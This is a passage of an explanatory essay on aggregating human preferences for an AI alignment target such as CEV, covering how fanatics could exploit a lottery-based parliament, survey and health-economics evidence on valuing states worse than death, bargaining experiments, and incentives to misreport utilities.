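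People's improved wishes would still conflict in places, and the page's method for handling those conflicts is Bostrom's parliament. A minority with a strong preference could use most of its influence on one decision. Animal-rights activists, for instance, wouldn't need to take control of the AI to protect animals, because most people would have little reason to insist on hurting animals once technology had made it unnecessary.

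A lottery seemed a fair starting point for such a parliament because it treats everybody the same, and nobody has to agree on a default or on who owns what. With eight billion people, each person, including the president of the United States, has one chance in eight billion of deciding everything.

However, people differ from moral theories in that, among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that it would be surprising if somebody believed in a moral theory on which an AI should hurt the other theories they believed in.

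### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg showed how much this matters in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He assumes that everyone has a delegate who represents them perfectly, which rules out failures caused by the AI misunderstanding someone. The delegates vote once, on which AI this one should build as its successor.

1. A few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic, and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. Cederborg calls this maximum punishment.
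2. The fanatics' delegates believe that every ballot has a chance of winning, so they plan to vote for maximum punishment.
3. The heretics' delegates believe the same, and so they see a small but real risk of maximum punishment.
4. The fanatics would give up a small chance of maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
5. The heretics would rather face the lesser punishment than a small risk of the maximum, and they have no other way to change the fanatics' votes. Most of them therefore agree to vote for it.
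6. The lesser punishment gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

"Lesser" can still mean something terrible, as long as the AI could devise something much worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for every heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for a quadrillion years.

Suppose that there are 99 heretics and one fanatic, with these utilities:

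| Outcome | Each heretic | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Heretics flourish | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −1,000 | 0.1 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000,000 | 1 |
| Expected result without a deal | about −100,000 | 0.01 |

Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery. If the AI measures gains from the lottery and maximizes the Nash product, with one factor for each person, it chooses the lesser punishment for certain. If maximum punishment were worth only −1,000,000 to the heretics, the solution would be a 20% chance of the lesser punishment and an 80% chance that the heretics flourish. As under range normalization, the heretics give up more because the AI could do something worse to them.

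The trick that was supposed to make the lottery harmless causes the damage. The delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the parliament actually follows the option with the most votes. Without bargaining, the vote would have been 99 to 1 for letting the heretics flourish, so the heretics accept a punishment to avoid a risk that doesn't exist. Running a real lottery and telling the delegates so would not help, because the same deal would then be reasonable for the heretics.

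The fanatics also have to be sincere. Someone who only pretended to want maximum punishment would, on winning the lottery, choose what they really wanted, and a delegate who represents them perfectly would vote for that. Sincere fanatics plan to vote for what they want most and aren't threatening anyone, so the rule Bostrom wanted against blackmail among his imaginary delegates doesn't apply to them. Their wish to do harm is believable without commitment, unlike the strategic threats that Nash studied.

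Newberry and Ord argued that their parliament resists fanaticism, since a theory can't get more delegates by declaring that everything is at stake. That is correct, but the fanatic in the table gets his influence from how much the heretics dread what he wants. Animal-rights activists have to give up other things they want in exchange for animal protections. The fanatic can offer not to do something terrible, which is worth far more to the heretics than anything an activist could offer.

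### How many people it takes

The problem doesn't require astronomical amounts of torture. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested imagining five people, one of them a sadist, in a world where the only goods are cake and spanking. Suppose each of the other four values their share of the cake at 1, getting nothing at 0 and a spanking at −4, and that any of the four would divide the cake among themselves. If all five have an equal chance of deciding, each of the four expects a utility of 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0, so they would do no worse by letting the sadist have all the cake if he spanked nobody.

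In general, let heaven be worth 1 to ordinary people, nothing 0 and hell −h. If a share s of people would create hell for everyone else, and all the others would choose the same heaven, an ordinary person's fallback is

(1 − s) − sh = 1 − s(1 + h).

This is zero when s = 1/(1 + h).

| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good (h) | Share that brings the fallback down to nothing | Number among eight billion people |
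|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 9 | 10% | 800 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.0000000125% | 1 |

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection and gave the figures in the third row. If 1% of people would really prefer to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, "they can steal the entire future". He attributed this to negative skew, meaning that somebody can do 100 times as much harm to others as a friend could do good with the same resources. He considered the problem more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to carry out CEV reliably.

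The formula can also be read as a judgment about gambles. When 1% of people are fanatics, the fallback is worth more than nothing only to a person who would take a 1% risk of hell for a 99% chance of heaven rather than have nothing. Whether or not a person would take that gamble, fanatics lower the fallback's value long before their share reaches the threshold. With h at 100, 20 million fanatics, a quarter of the number in the table, would already reduce it by a quarter.

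People's ideas of heaven also differ, which lowers the threshold. If other people's favorite futures are worth only half as much to Ben as his own, and h is still 100, about 0.5% instead of 1% is enough to reduce the value of his fallback to zero.

But the fallback only sets the worst deal that people would accept, and they might get a better one. Suppose the 1% would be as happy with all the world's resources as with everyone else in hell, and that each side's utility rises in proportion to its share of the resources. If h is 100, maximizing the Nash product with each person counted equally leaves 98% of the resources to everyone else. The fanatics get everything only when h reaches 9,900. Yudkowsky's 1% could therefore steal the entire future if they could push everyone else down to the worst acceptable deal, but not under every bargaining rule. However, a sufficiently powerful AI could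 create hells so bad that h far exceeds 9,900, and the fanatics would then get everything under the Nash product too.

### Whether such people would still want this after reflection

One reply is that fanatics are rare, and that under CEV they would first learn everything the AI knows. People who want heretics tortured forever might be confused, and might drop the idea once they understood more.

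*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey suggesting that people who want others to suffer forever may not be rare. The survey asked 1,084 people in several countries whether humanity ought to create a hell, with endless torment for the wicked, if none already exists. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for evil people, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

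These shares are far above 1%, but wanting a hell for the wicked is different from wanting one for everyone else. Suppose that 12% of people would each condemn a different 1% of humanity, chosen more or less at random. An average person's risk of hell under the lottery would then be 0.12%, and an h of about 830 would reduce the value of their fallback to zero. For somebody whom all the punishers considered evil, the risk would be the full 12%, and the fallback would reach zero at an h of only 7 or 8. Answering a survey also has no consequences for the respondent, and the answers are weak evidence of what people would want after learning everything an AI knows.

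The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that nearly everyone would want something good after enough reflection. On this view, dictators do much of their harm to stay in power, and wouldn't need to if their power were secure. Like other people, they have friends, a sense of beauty and a wish for their country to flourish. Somebody who hated Bob might torture him forever on Earth, but only a very unusual mind would fill the universe with copies of Bob to torture.

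Commenters were less sure. One suggested that a religious zealot might come to value hell for its own sake, as part of a just world, and go on wanting it after concluding that there is no God. According to the survey report, some fanatics would probably keep their values after reflection, partly because their certainty that they are right makes them resist reconsidering.

The essay is about whether a future controlled by one bad person would be better than an empty one. There, it may be enough that such a person would probably turn out well. In the comments, the essay's author was over 90% confident that Putin would. But if we were only 90% confident about each person in a parliament of billions, we would have to expect up to 10% of them to turn out badly, and in Yudkowsky's example 1% is enough. So reflection would have to reform almost everyone. Short of that, it could still help a lot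 by making hatred easier to satisfy, because the rest of humanity would have little to fear for themselves from someone content to punish Bob alone.

Cederborg replies that the argument doesn't depend on religion or on any particular group. Whichever population the parliament represents, it gives the biggest advantage to the people who most want to do severe harm and whose wish to do so best survives reflection. Those people could be very far from average.

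### Bounded fears and redesigned minds

Critics have also questioned how large h could be. If the heretics' utility for the maximum punishment can't be much lower than for the lesser one, they won't accept the lesser punishment for certain to avoid a small risk of the maximum. In the example, a lower bound of −1,000 would raise the heretics' fallback from about −100,000 to −9. They would then refuse the lesser punishment, but would still accept a future considerably worse than nothing. A bound of −10 would raise their fallback to 0.89. Bounding utilities therefore works well only if the bound is close to zero, but such a bound would understate many people's real fears.

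Cederborg expects a large gap between the two punishments to remain. He limits the lesser one to horrors the heretic can comprehend, whereas the AI could design the maximum one without that limit. Such a gap is plausible if dread keeps growing with the severity of an outcome. But a person's willingness to gamble may not differ much between two fates that are both far worse than anything they have experienced.

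Another hope is that negative skew is an accident of evolution. Our ancestors could lose everything in a moment but rarely gain as much, so pain may have become stronger than pleasure. Minds designed for well-being might feel both equally strongly. If h were 1, 50% of the population would be needed to reduce the fallback's value to zero, and 1% would lower it only from 1 to 0.98.

But CEV counts the wishes of people alive now, and they would bargain based on their present fears, corrected only by knowledge and reflection. They also care about others. A fanatic who won the lottery would have no reason to create minds that suffer only mildly, and the lesser punishment Cederborg describes already includes minds created to make the heretic suffer on their behalf. Redesigning minds could help only if people agreed on it before the bargaining, or if nobody could undo it afterward.

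### Excluding harmful preferences

Excluding any group makes it harder for everyone to agree on what the AI should do, and a group that expected to be excluded might fight to stop the project. This is true even of the fanatics, although leaving them out may seem simpler and few people would object.

It is also hard to know whom to exclude. Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants all suffering to end. Jeff sincerely says the same, but he assumes that everyone would agree with him if they were better informed. If he learned that most people would still eat meat after full reflection, he would want them punished. Nobody could tell the two apart in a political debate, yet the parliament would give Jeff far more influence than Todd. Excluding everyone who wanted eternal torture would give the largest advantage to those who wanted the next worst thing. Even a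 person who wanted only a minor punishment for everyone could demand something in return for giving it up, such as extra resources or more say over distant galaxies.

Cederborg therefore proposes, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, to include everyone but restrict which of their preferences count. The AI would take a preference about a person into account only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Ben fails both tests, so the delegates don't have to fear it and Ben has no reason to accept a lesser punishment. A friend's wish for Ben to recover from an illness still counts.

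The rule removes the threat in Cederborg's example, but it is harder to apply elsewhere. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Ben's soul, which looks like concern for Ben's well-being unless someone decides what well-being is. The rule also protects only the people the AI consults. A sadist's wish for new minds to suffer would be a preference about those minds and not about Ben, even if it horrified him. Almost everything people do affects others, so we would also need to decide whether a wish is about Steve or merely affects him. Cederborg calls this kind of influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe design, and he doesn't claim to have a complete design.

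He also argues that the rule is incompatible with any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops enjoying it. They all care equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that follows Cederborg's rule would leave him alone.

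So the two aims can conflict. The conflict matters less in a group whose members value autonomy, since they might ask the AI to leave Dave alone. But Dave would then depend on the others' goodwill, and Cederborg wants him to be safe even without it.

### Without the lottery

We could drop the lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A tiny group of fanatics would then have nothing to bargain with. But Cederborg argues in a January 2025 post that any majority whose members agree about everything could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

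Suppose that 51% of people think it would be "sort of nice" for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under majority voting, they would get their way even though their preference is weak. The same happens under any voting rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing an option if it beats every other option one on one. Including lotteries among the options makes no difference, since the majority can vote for a "lottery" that always produces what it wants.

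In ordinary politics, a narrow majority with only a mild wish to persecute the minority would not risk a civil war over it, and courts and constitutions would also stand in its way. With an AI that could overpower any resistance, the majority could persecute the minority without risk. Restoring the lottery makes persecution risky again, because the minority would have a 49% chance of deciding everything without regard for the majority. The majority would readily give up its wish in return for the minority's votes on other matters. So the lottery protects a large minority from a majority that hardly cares, but it exposes everyone to a small minority that cares a great deal about doing harm. The lottery could be kept and only Pareto improvements on it allowed, but there may not be any.

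Besides a lottery or majority rule, the AI could scale each person's utilities from worst to best and add them up. If cruelty raises the utility of each of the 51% by 0.01 and lowers that of each of the 49% by 1, then for every 100 people the majority gains about half a point in total and the minority loses 49, so the AI leaves the minority alone. Unlike a vote count, this rule takes into account how much each person stands to gain or lose. But it also gives less weight to people who greatly dread what the AI could do, and a majority that cared enough could still outweigh the minority.

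Other scales have weaknesses too. Cederborg gives the example of Bob, who wants one exact outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Suppose the AI scales utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across all the options. With N options, Bob's favorite ends up about √N above the rest, while for someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the difference is only 2. With more than about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> options, Bob would outvote eight billion such people even if they all regarded his favorite as one of the bad options. An AI that could arrange the world in countless ways would have far more options than that. If utilities were instead scaled from each person's worst outcome to their best, Bob would have no more weight than anyone else.

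## Whether the anchors can be measured and honestly reported

Ben's −90 for the horror and −8 for no agreement have helped set his weight in several calculations. A real decision-maker would have to get these numbers from Ben, who may not know them and may have good reason to lie. Health economists have asked the public for similar numbers for decades, and they had to choose a zero point for their scale.

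### Health states worse than dead

Health services want to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, so they need one scale for both. They usually assign 1 to full health and 0 to being dead. A year in a state worth 0.6 then counts as 0.6 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Many of the values come from surveys that use EQ-5D, a standard description of health covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety.

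The surveys often ask time trade-off questions. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, participants chose between 10 years in a given health state and a shorter time in full health, and the researchers varied the shorter time until the two options seemed equally good. If 10 years in the state are as good as 6 in full health, the state is worth 0.6.

This question can't produce a value below 0 because, as *Time trade-off* points out, nobody can live a negative number of years. Participants who would rather be dead than in the state therefore chose instead between dying at once and spending 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. If the two options seem equally good, the x healthy years make up for the years in the state, so the state is worth −x/(10 − x). Somebody who needs five healthy years to make up for five in the state gives it a value of −1. The researchers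 measured time in steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −39, from a person who needs nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state.

One such answer can outweigh many others. If nine people value a state at 0.2 and a tenth at −39, the average is −3.72, even though nine of the ten think the state is better than being dead. *The QALY is ableist* notes that negative values have no lower limit in theory, and that researchers usually restrict them, "rather arbitrarily", to −1 or above.

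The Canadian researchers did this by replacing each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukemia, replaced every value below −1 with −1. Either method raises the average in the example to about 0.08, but both change what people's answers mean. Someone who needs 39 good years for each bad one now counts almost the same as someone who needs nine. A lower bound on Ben's utilities would likewise replace his fears with milder ones.

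A newer question builds in the limit by adding 10 years of full health before 10 years in the bad state. Respondents say how many of the healthy years they would give up to avoid the bad state. A person who would rather die at once than live through all 20 years gets −1. According to *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, such an answer means "−1 or lower", since the person might have given up more healthy years if the question had offered them. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that adding healthy years for every state confused respondents and made their answers depend on how the researchers framed the question. The composite version therefore keeps the older question for states that people consider better than dead.

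### How much good makes up for the bad

The question about states worse than dead comes close to asking how much happiness makes up for suffering. An answer of −4 means that it takes four healthy years to offset each year in the state. Any answer below −1 therefore shows negative skew on this scale.

People differ a great deal in how low their values go. In the English data behind *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, some respondents never gave a value below 0, even for the worst state EQ-5D can describe, perhaps because they don't believe any state is worse than being dead. Others went down to −1 and might have gone lower.

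Several studies found that the average negative value hardly changes as states become more severe, which made the answers look careless. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, propose instead that each person has their own threshold at which a state becomes worse than dead. Suppose only one person considers a state worse than dead and values it at −0.4. For a more severe state, that person answers −0.6, but two others cross their thresholds and answer −0.1 each. The average of the negative values rises to −0.27, although everybody thinks the second state is worse.

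These answers don't directly give the numbers that range normalization needs. They compare lengths of time, and someone who would accept one bad year for nine good ones might not accept a 10% risk of a bad life for a 90% chance of a good one. They also concern illnesses that people can picture. The worst outcome a powerful AI could bring about could be far worse than anything in the questionnaire, in a range where the survey format cuts off the answers or respondents have no basis for giving one.

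### Dead or the worst state as zero

A simpler survey method asks people to rate states of health from 0, the worst they can imagine, to 100, the best. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* gives a formula for moving the zero to being dead:

(rating of the state − rating of dead) / (rating of full health − rating of dead).

This is range normalization with being dead as the lower anchor. Suppose two people both rate a health state at 60 and full health at 100, but one rates being dead at 20 and the other at 50.

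| | Dead at 20 | Dead at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of the worst health imaginable | −0.25 | −1 |
| Distance from worst to full health | 1.25 | 2 |

On the original scale, where the worst health is zero, moving from the worst health to full health counts as 100 points for both people, so everyone has the same influence on the average value of an improvement. On the new scale, the same move counts 1.6 times as much for the second person as for the first, so the people who think bad health is worst compared with death have the most influence.

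Health economists have a practical reason to set zero at being dead. If the worst state is zero and death has no place on the scale, the scale can't show whether a life-saving operation does more good than a hip replacement. But states judged worse than dead then get negative values, with implications that the full title of *The QALY is ableist* calls unethical. If a state is worth −0.5, keeping a patient alive in it for another year counts as a loss of half a QALY, even if the patient wants to live. Cutting values off at −1 limits the size of this loss but doesn't remove it.

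### Which zero bargainers use

Experiments on bargaining usually avoid these difficulties by using money and telling both sides the fallback each will get if they fail to agree. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, explain that when two people divide a fixed sum and value every pound equally, all the well-known bargaining solutions give them the same gain over no agreement. If one person's fallback rises by £1, that person should get 50p more and the other 50p less. If people instead measured gains from receiving nothing, they would divide the money equally and fallbacks wouldn't matter. Adding the size of the effect of a person's own fallback to the size of the effect of the other's shows which lower anchor people use. The sum is 1 if they measure gains from no agreement and 0 if they ignore fallbacks.

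An earlier experiment, *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), drew the fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the sum. The measure was about 0.4 when both sides made a single demand simultaneously and about 0.6 when they could exchange offers. Risk aversion could not explain this, but a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff could.

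People may ignore advantages they got by luck, so the 176 participants in the 2017 study, at the University of Aberdeen, had to earn their fallbacks. They spent five minutes converting the letters of words into numbers, at 15p a word, and then bargained in pairs over £10. Some had shorter words, so the fallbacks were usually unequal, and in about a quarter of the pairs one person's fallback was above £5.

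| | One demand each | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks below £5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Equal division explains much of the pattern. When both fallbacks were below £5, about half of all agreements split the money equally. When one was above £5, an equal split would have cost that person money, and only 5–8% of agreements were equal. Only the 0.82 estimate is within the margin of error of the theory's prediction of 1. People seem to start from an equal split and take their fallbacks fully into account only when an equal split would leave someone worse off than refusing. Some split equally even then. Anbarci and Feltovich recount a 1982 experiment in which people who bargained face to face often divided the money equally, although one of them could have had much more by refusing.

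In the earlier wage example, the worker's outside option, another job at $50 a day, sets a floor but doesn't move the zero. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested this idea against the common practice of treating the outside option as the disagreement payoff, and report that it predicted outcomes well by comparison. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, combined outside options with differences in patience, in the risk of breakdown and in who moved first. Their results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and people without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Still, behavior changed in the predicted direction, by 48–88% of the predicted amount depending on the measure. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of what matters in a negotiation more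 than they support its numerical predictions.

### What people call the best compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked Americans to judge plans in which, unlike bargainers, they had no stake. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals to help three equally large groups, for example by making medical visits cheaper. In one scenario, one proposal saves one group $1 a visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

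The sum and the product favored different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios built from savings of 1, 51 and 101, but in about 17% of scenarios with savings drawn at random from 1 to 101. The researchers chose 18 of the conflicting scenarios, described each with four kinds of benefit, and collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. Depending on the condition, participants saw a chart whose areas show the sums, a chart whose volumes show the products, both charts or neither.

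| Charts | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Areas | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

The rest chose a third proposal. Most people favored the product even when they saw the area chart, which should make the sum look attractive. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When the same proposal was best by both the sum and the product, only 42% of people without a chart chose it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favored the product more strongly than people did. But when the same proposal was best by both rules, GPT-4 did better than random guessing only if it was given a description of how to compute the product.

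Moore and colleagues compare rules without varying the zero. They put the disagreement point at 1, the smallest benefit in any proposal, but multiply the benefits themselves, which measures gains from 0. Since each benefit is an improvement on the present, this amounts to setting zero at the status quo. A different zero could change which proposal has the larger product. If a failure to agree made visits $40 more expensive for everyone, the gains over no agreement would be 41, 141 and 141 under the unequal proposal and 91 for each group under the equal one. The unequal proposal would then have the larger product, 815,121 against 753,571. The participants' answers therefore support multiplying gains over the status quo. Someone would have to repeat the study with different costs of failure to find out whether participants would support multiplying gains over no agreement.

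### Reasons to lie

Participants in surveys like these gain nothing by lying, because their answers don't affect their own weight. Ben's answers would affect his, so he would have a reason to lie, and which lie would help him depends on which of the three zeros is used.

| Zero at | Ben's lie | Distances (Ana, Ben) if he is honest | Distances if he lies | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | The horror is worth −10, not −90 | 20, 100 | 20, 20 | X becomes Y |
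| No agreement | No agreement is worth −3, not −8 | 12, 18 | 12, 13 | X becomes Y |
| Status quo | A palace is worth 10, not 20 | 10, 20 | 10, 10 | X becomes Y |

When the worst outcome is set to zero, people benefit from understating their fears. Doing so carries some risk for Ben if the AI also uses his answers to compare plans. Suppose the AI later has to choose between the status quo and a plan that gives Ana her best outcome but has a 60% chance of putting Ben through the horror. On Ben's honest scale, he loses 0.54 on average and Ana gains 0.5, so the AI rejects the plan. If he has said that the horror is worth only −10, he appears to lose 0.3, and the AI chooses the plan. But the lie does him no harm if nobody will ever propose the horror.

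If no agreement is set to zero, people have a reason to overstate their fallback. If nobody may end up below their fallback, Ben could even rule out X, which gives him 3, by claiming that no agreement is worth 5 to him. But Ana could rule out Y by making the same claim. Unless they can use a lottery, no plan would then remain, although both of them would be better off with either plan than with no agreement. Fallbacks are at least easier to check than fears, because Ben can show a job offer or a bank balance, but only he knows how much he dreads the horror.

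With the status quo as zero, Ben already gets Y if he is honest, so the third row needs an addition to the example. Suppose that the AI could also build him a palace, worth 20 to him and −20 to Ana. The palace would not be chosen, since its total score is −1, but it doubles Ben's distance and halves his weight, so X wins by 1.15 to 0.90. If he pretends to like the palace no more than Y, his weight returns to its earlier value and Y wins. The same lie works with other zeros but has less effect when the zero is far below the status quo. With the horror as zero, the palace would lengthen Ben's scale only from 100 to 110.

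Using the status quo as the lower anchor also encourages people to exaggerate their complaints, because scores can fall without limit. Ana could defeat Y by claiming that it would leave her slightly worse off than today, and that claim alone would be enough if the AI bans losses.

### When everybody lies

Ana can lie too. If Ben says that the horror is worth −10 and Ana says that it is worth −5, her distance falls to 15 and the choice returns to X. The choice depends on the gap between X and Y as a share of each person's whole scale. Ben makes his share as large as possible by claiming that X is as bad as the horror, and Ana does so by claiming the same about Y. If both do this, each plan scores 1 with one person and 0 with the other, so the plans tie.

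Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, people do better by seeming less cautious. In the earlier pie example, the cautious person would get half under either rule by pretending to value every slice equally. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reports a stronger result for the Nash solution. If everyone knows how the others rank the outcomes, and only attitudes to risk are private, each person does best by reporting the least cautious attitude that fits their ranking, whatever the others report. When there is only one good to divide, everyone then gets the same amount.

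Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studies what happens when people can also lie about their rankings. Any number of people divide a stock of goods by relative utilitarianism, and each may report any utility function that rises with the amount received and is not risk-loving. He finds that certain fair divisions are stable, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own report. These are the divisions that would result if everyone had the same budget and bought what they really liked best, at prices that leave nothing unsold.

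For example, suppose there are 10 apples and 10 pears. Ana likes an apple twice as much as a pear, and Ben likes a pear twice as much as an apple. With equal budgets and equal prices, Ana buys all the apples and Ben buys all the pears. Neither would rather have what the other bought, since each could have afforded it.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had proved the same for two people under a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Lying can thus remove much of the difference between the rules and still leave a reasonable division. Other stable results may exist, although Sobel's 1998 working paper on relative utilitarianism gives conditions under which no stable result has people each reporting a single utility function with certainty. Kıbrıs also warns that lying can lead to inefficient results.

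This is reassuring about the division of goods, but less so about the choice of zero. When people divide goods that everyone wants, each person's worst outcome is receiving nothing, and everyone knows it. Nobody can make that outcome seem better or worse without also changing how much they seem to value the goods. Ben's horror is not a bundle of goods, so he can change the value he reports for it without changing his reports about X and Y.

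### Making honesty pay

Peitler's procedure is a game for reaching the largest sum of normalized utilities, with zero set at no agreement. The arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's utilities. Each player proposes an outcome and claims how much it is worth to every player on the scale from 0 to 1. If all the proposals are identical, the arbitrator carries out that outcome. If there are two different proposals, the players take turns accepting or rejecting the one with the larger total of claimed values, starting with those who proposed the other one. A player who rejects it enters a lottery, with a chance of winning equal to the value claimed for that player in the rejected proposal. A player who wins the lottery may choose any outcome. If the player loses, there is no agreement.

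On this scale, X is worth 1 to Ana and 0.61 to Ben, and Y is worth 0.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Suppose there are also two lopsided outcomes, each of which gives one person their best and leaves the other no better off than without a deal. If both propose X with honest claims, X happens. Ben could instead propose Y and claim that it is worth 0.7 to Ana and 1 to himself. His claims add up to 1.7, which is more than X's 1.61, so Y is the one tested. Ana rejects Y because it is worth only 0.5 to her and rejecting it gives her a 70% chance of her best outcome. If she wins, she can pick the lopsided outcome that leaves Ben no better off than without a deal.

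Honest claims for Y would add up to only 1.5, so the test would apply to X. Ben could reject X, but a 61% chance of his best outcome is worth no more to him than X. If both had proposed Y, Ana could propose X with claims that are slightly below the true values but still add up to more than 1.5, and both would accept.

The game relies on strong assumptions. The players must know one another's utilities, because each must judge how much a plan is worth to the others. A couple or two old business partners might know each other well enough for this, but eight billion strangers could not. Every outcome on the list must leave everyone at least as well off as no agreement would, at least one of the best plans must make everyone strictly better off, and the lopsided outcomes must be available. Each player must also work out what the others will do at each step.

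People may not be honest even when it clearly pays. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) had 40 students trade as buyers and sellers for 50 rounds. Each student knew only what the item was worth to them, which is the price at which a deal is no better than no deal. Both sides made sealed offers and traded if the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked. Normally the price is halfway between the two offers, so each side gains by shading its offer but risks losing the trade. Parco and Murphy added a bonus that made each student's earnings depend only on the other side's offer. Lying could then only lose trades, and the instructions made this plain. Yet 45% of buyers' offers and 41% of sellers' offers differed from the truth by more than five units in the direction that would normally help them, compared with 68% and 81% without the bonus. With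 the bonus, about 11% of mutually beneficial trades still failed.

Peitler's game also depends on which outcome is the zero. It discourages inflated claims because a rejected proposal can actually end in no agreement. In a version with the status quo as zero, a losing ticket would leave things as they are, which is easy to arrange. With the worst outcome as zero, a losing ticket would have to bring about that outcome. X is worth 0.93 to Ben on that scale, so to test his claim, the AI would have to be ready to expose him to a 7% risk of his worst outcome.
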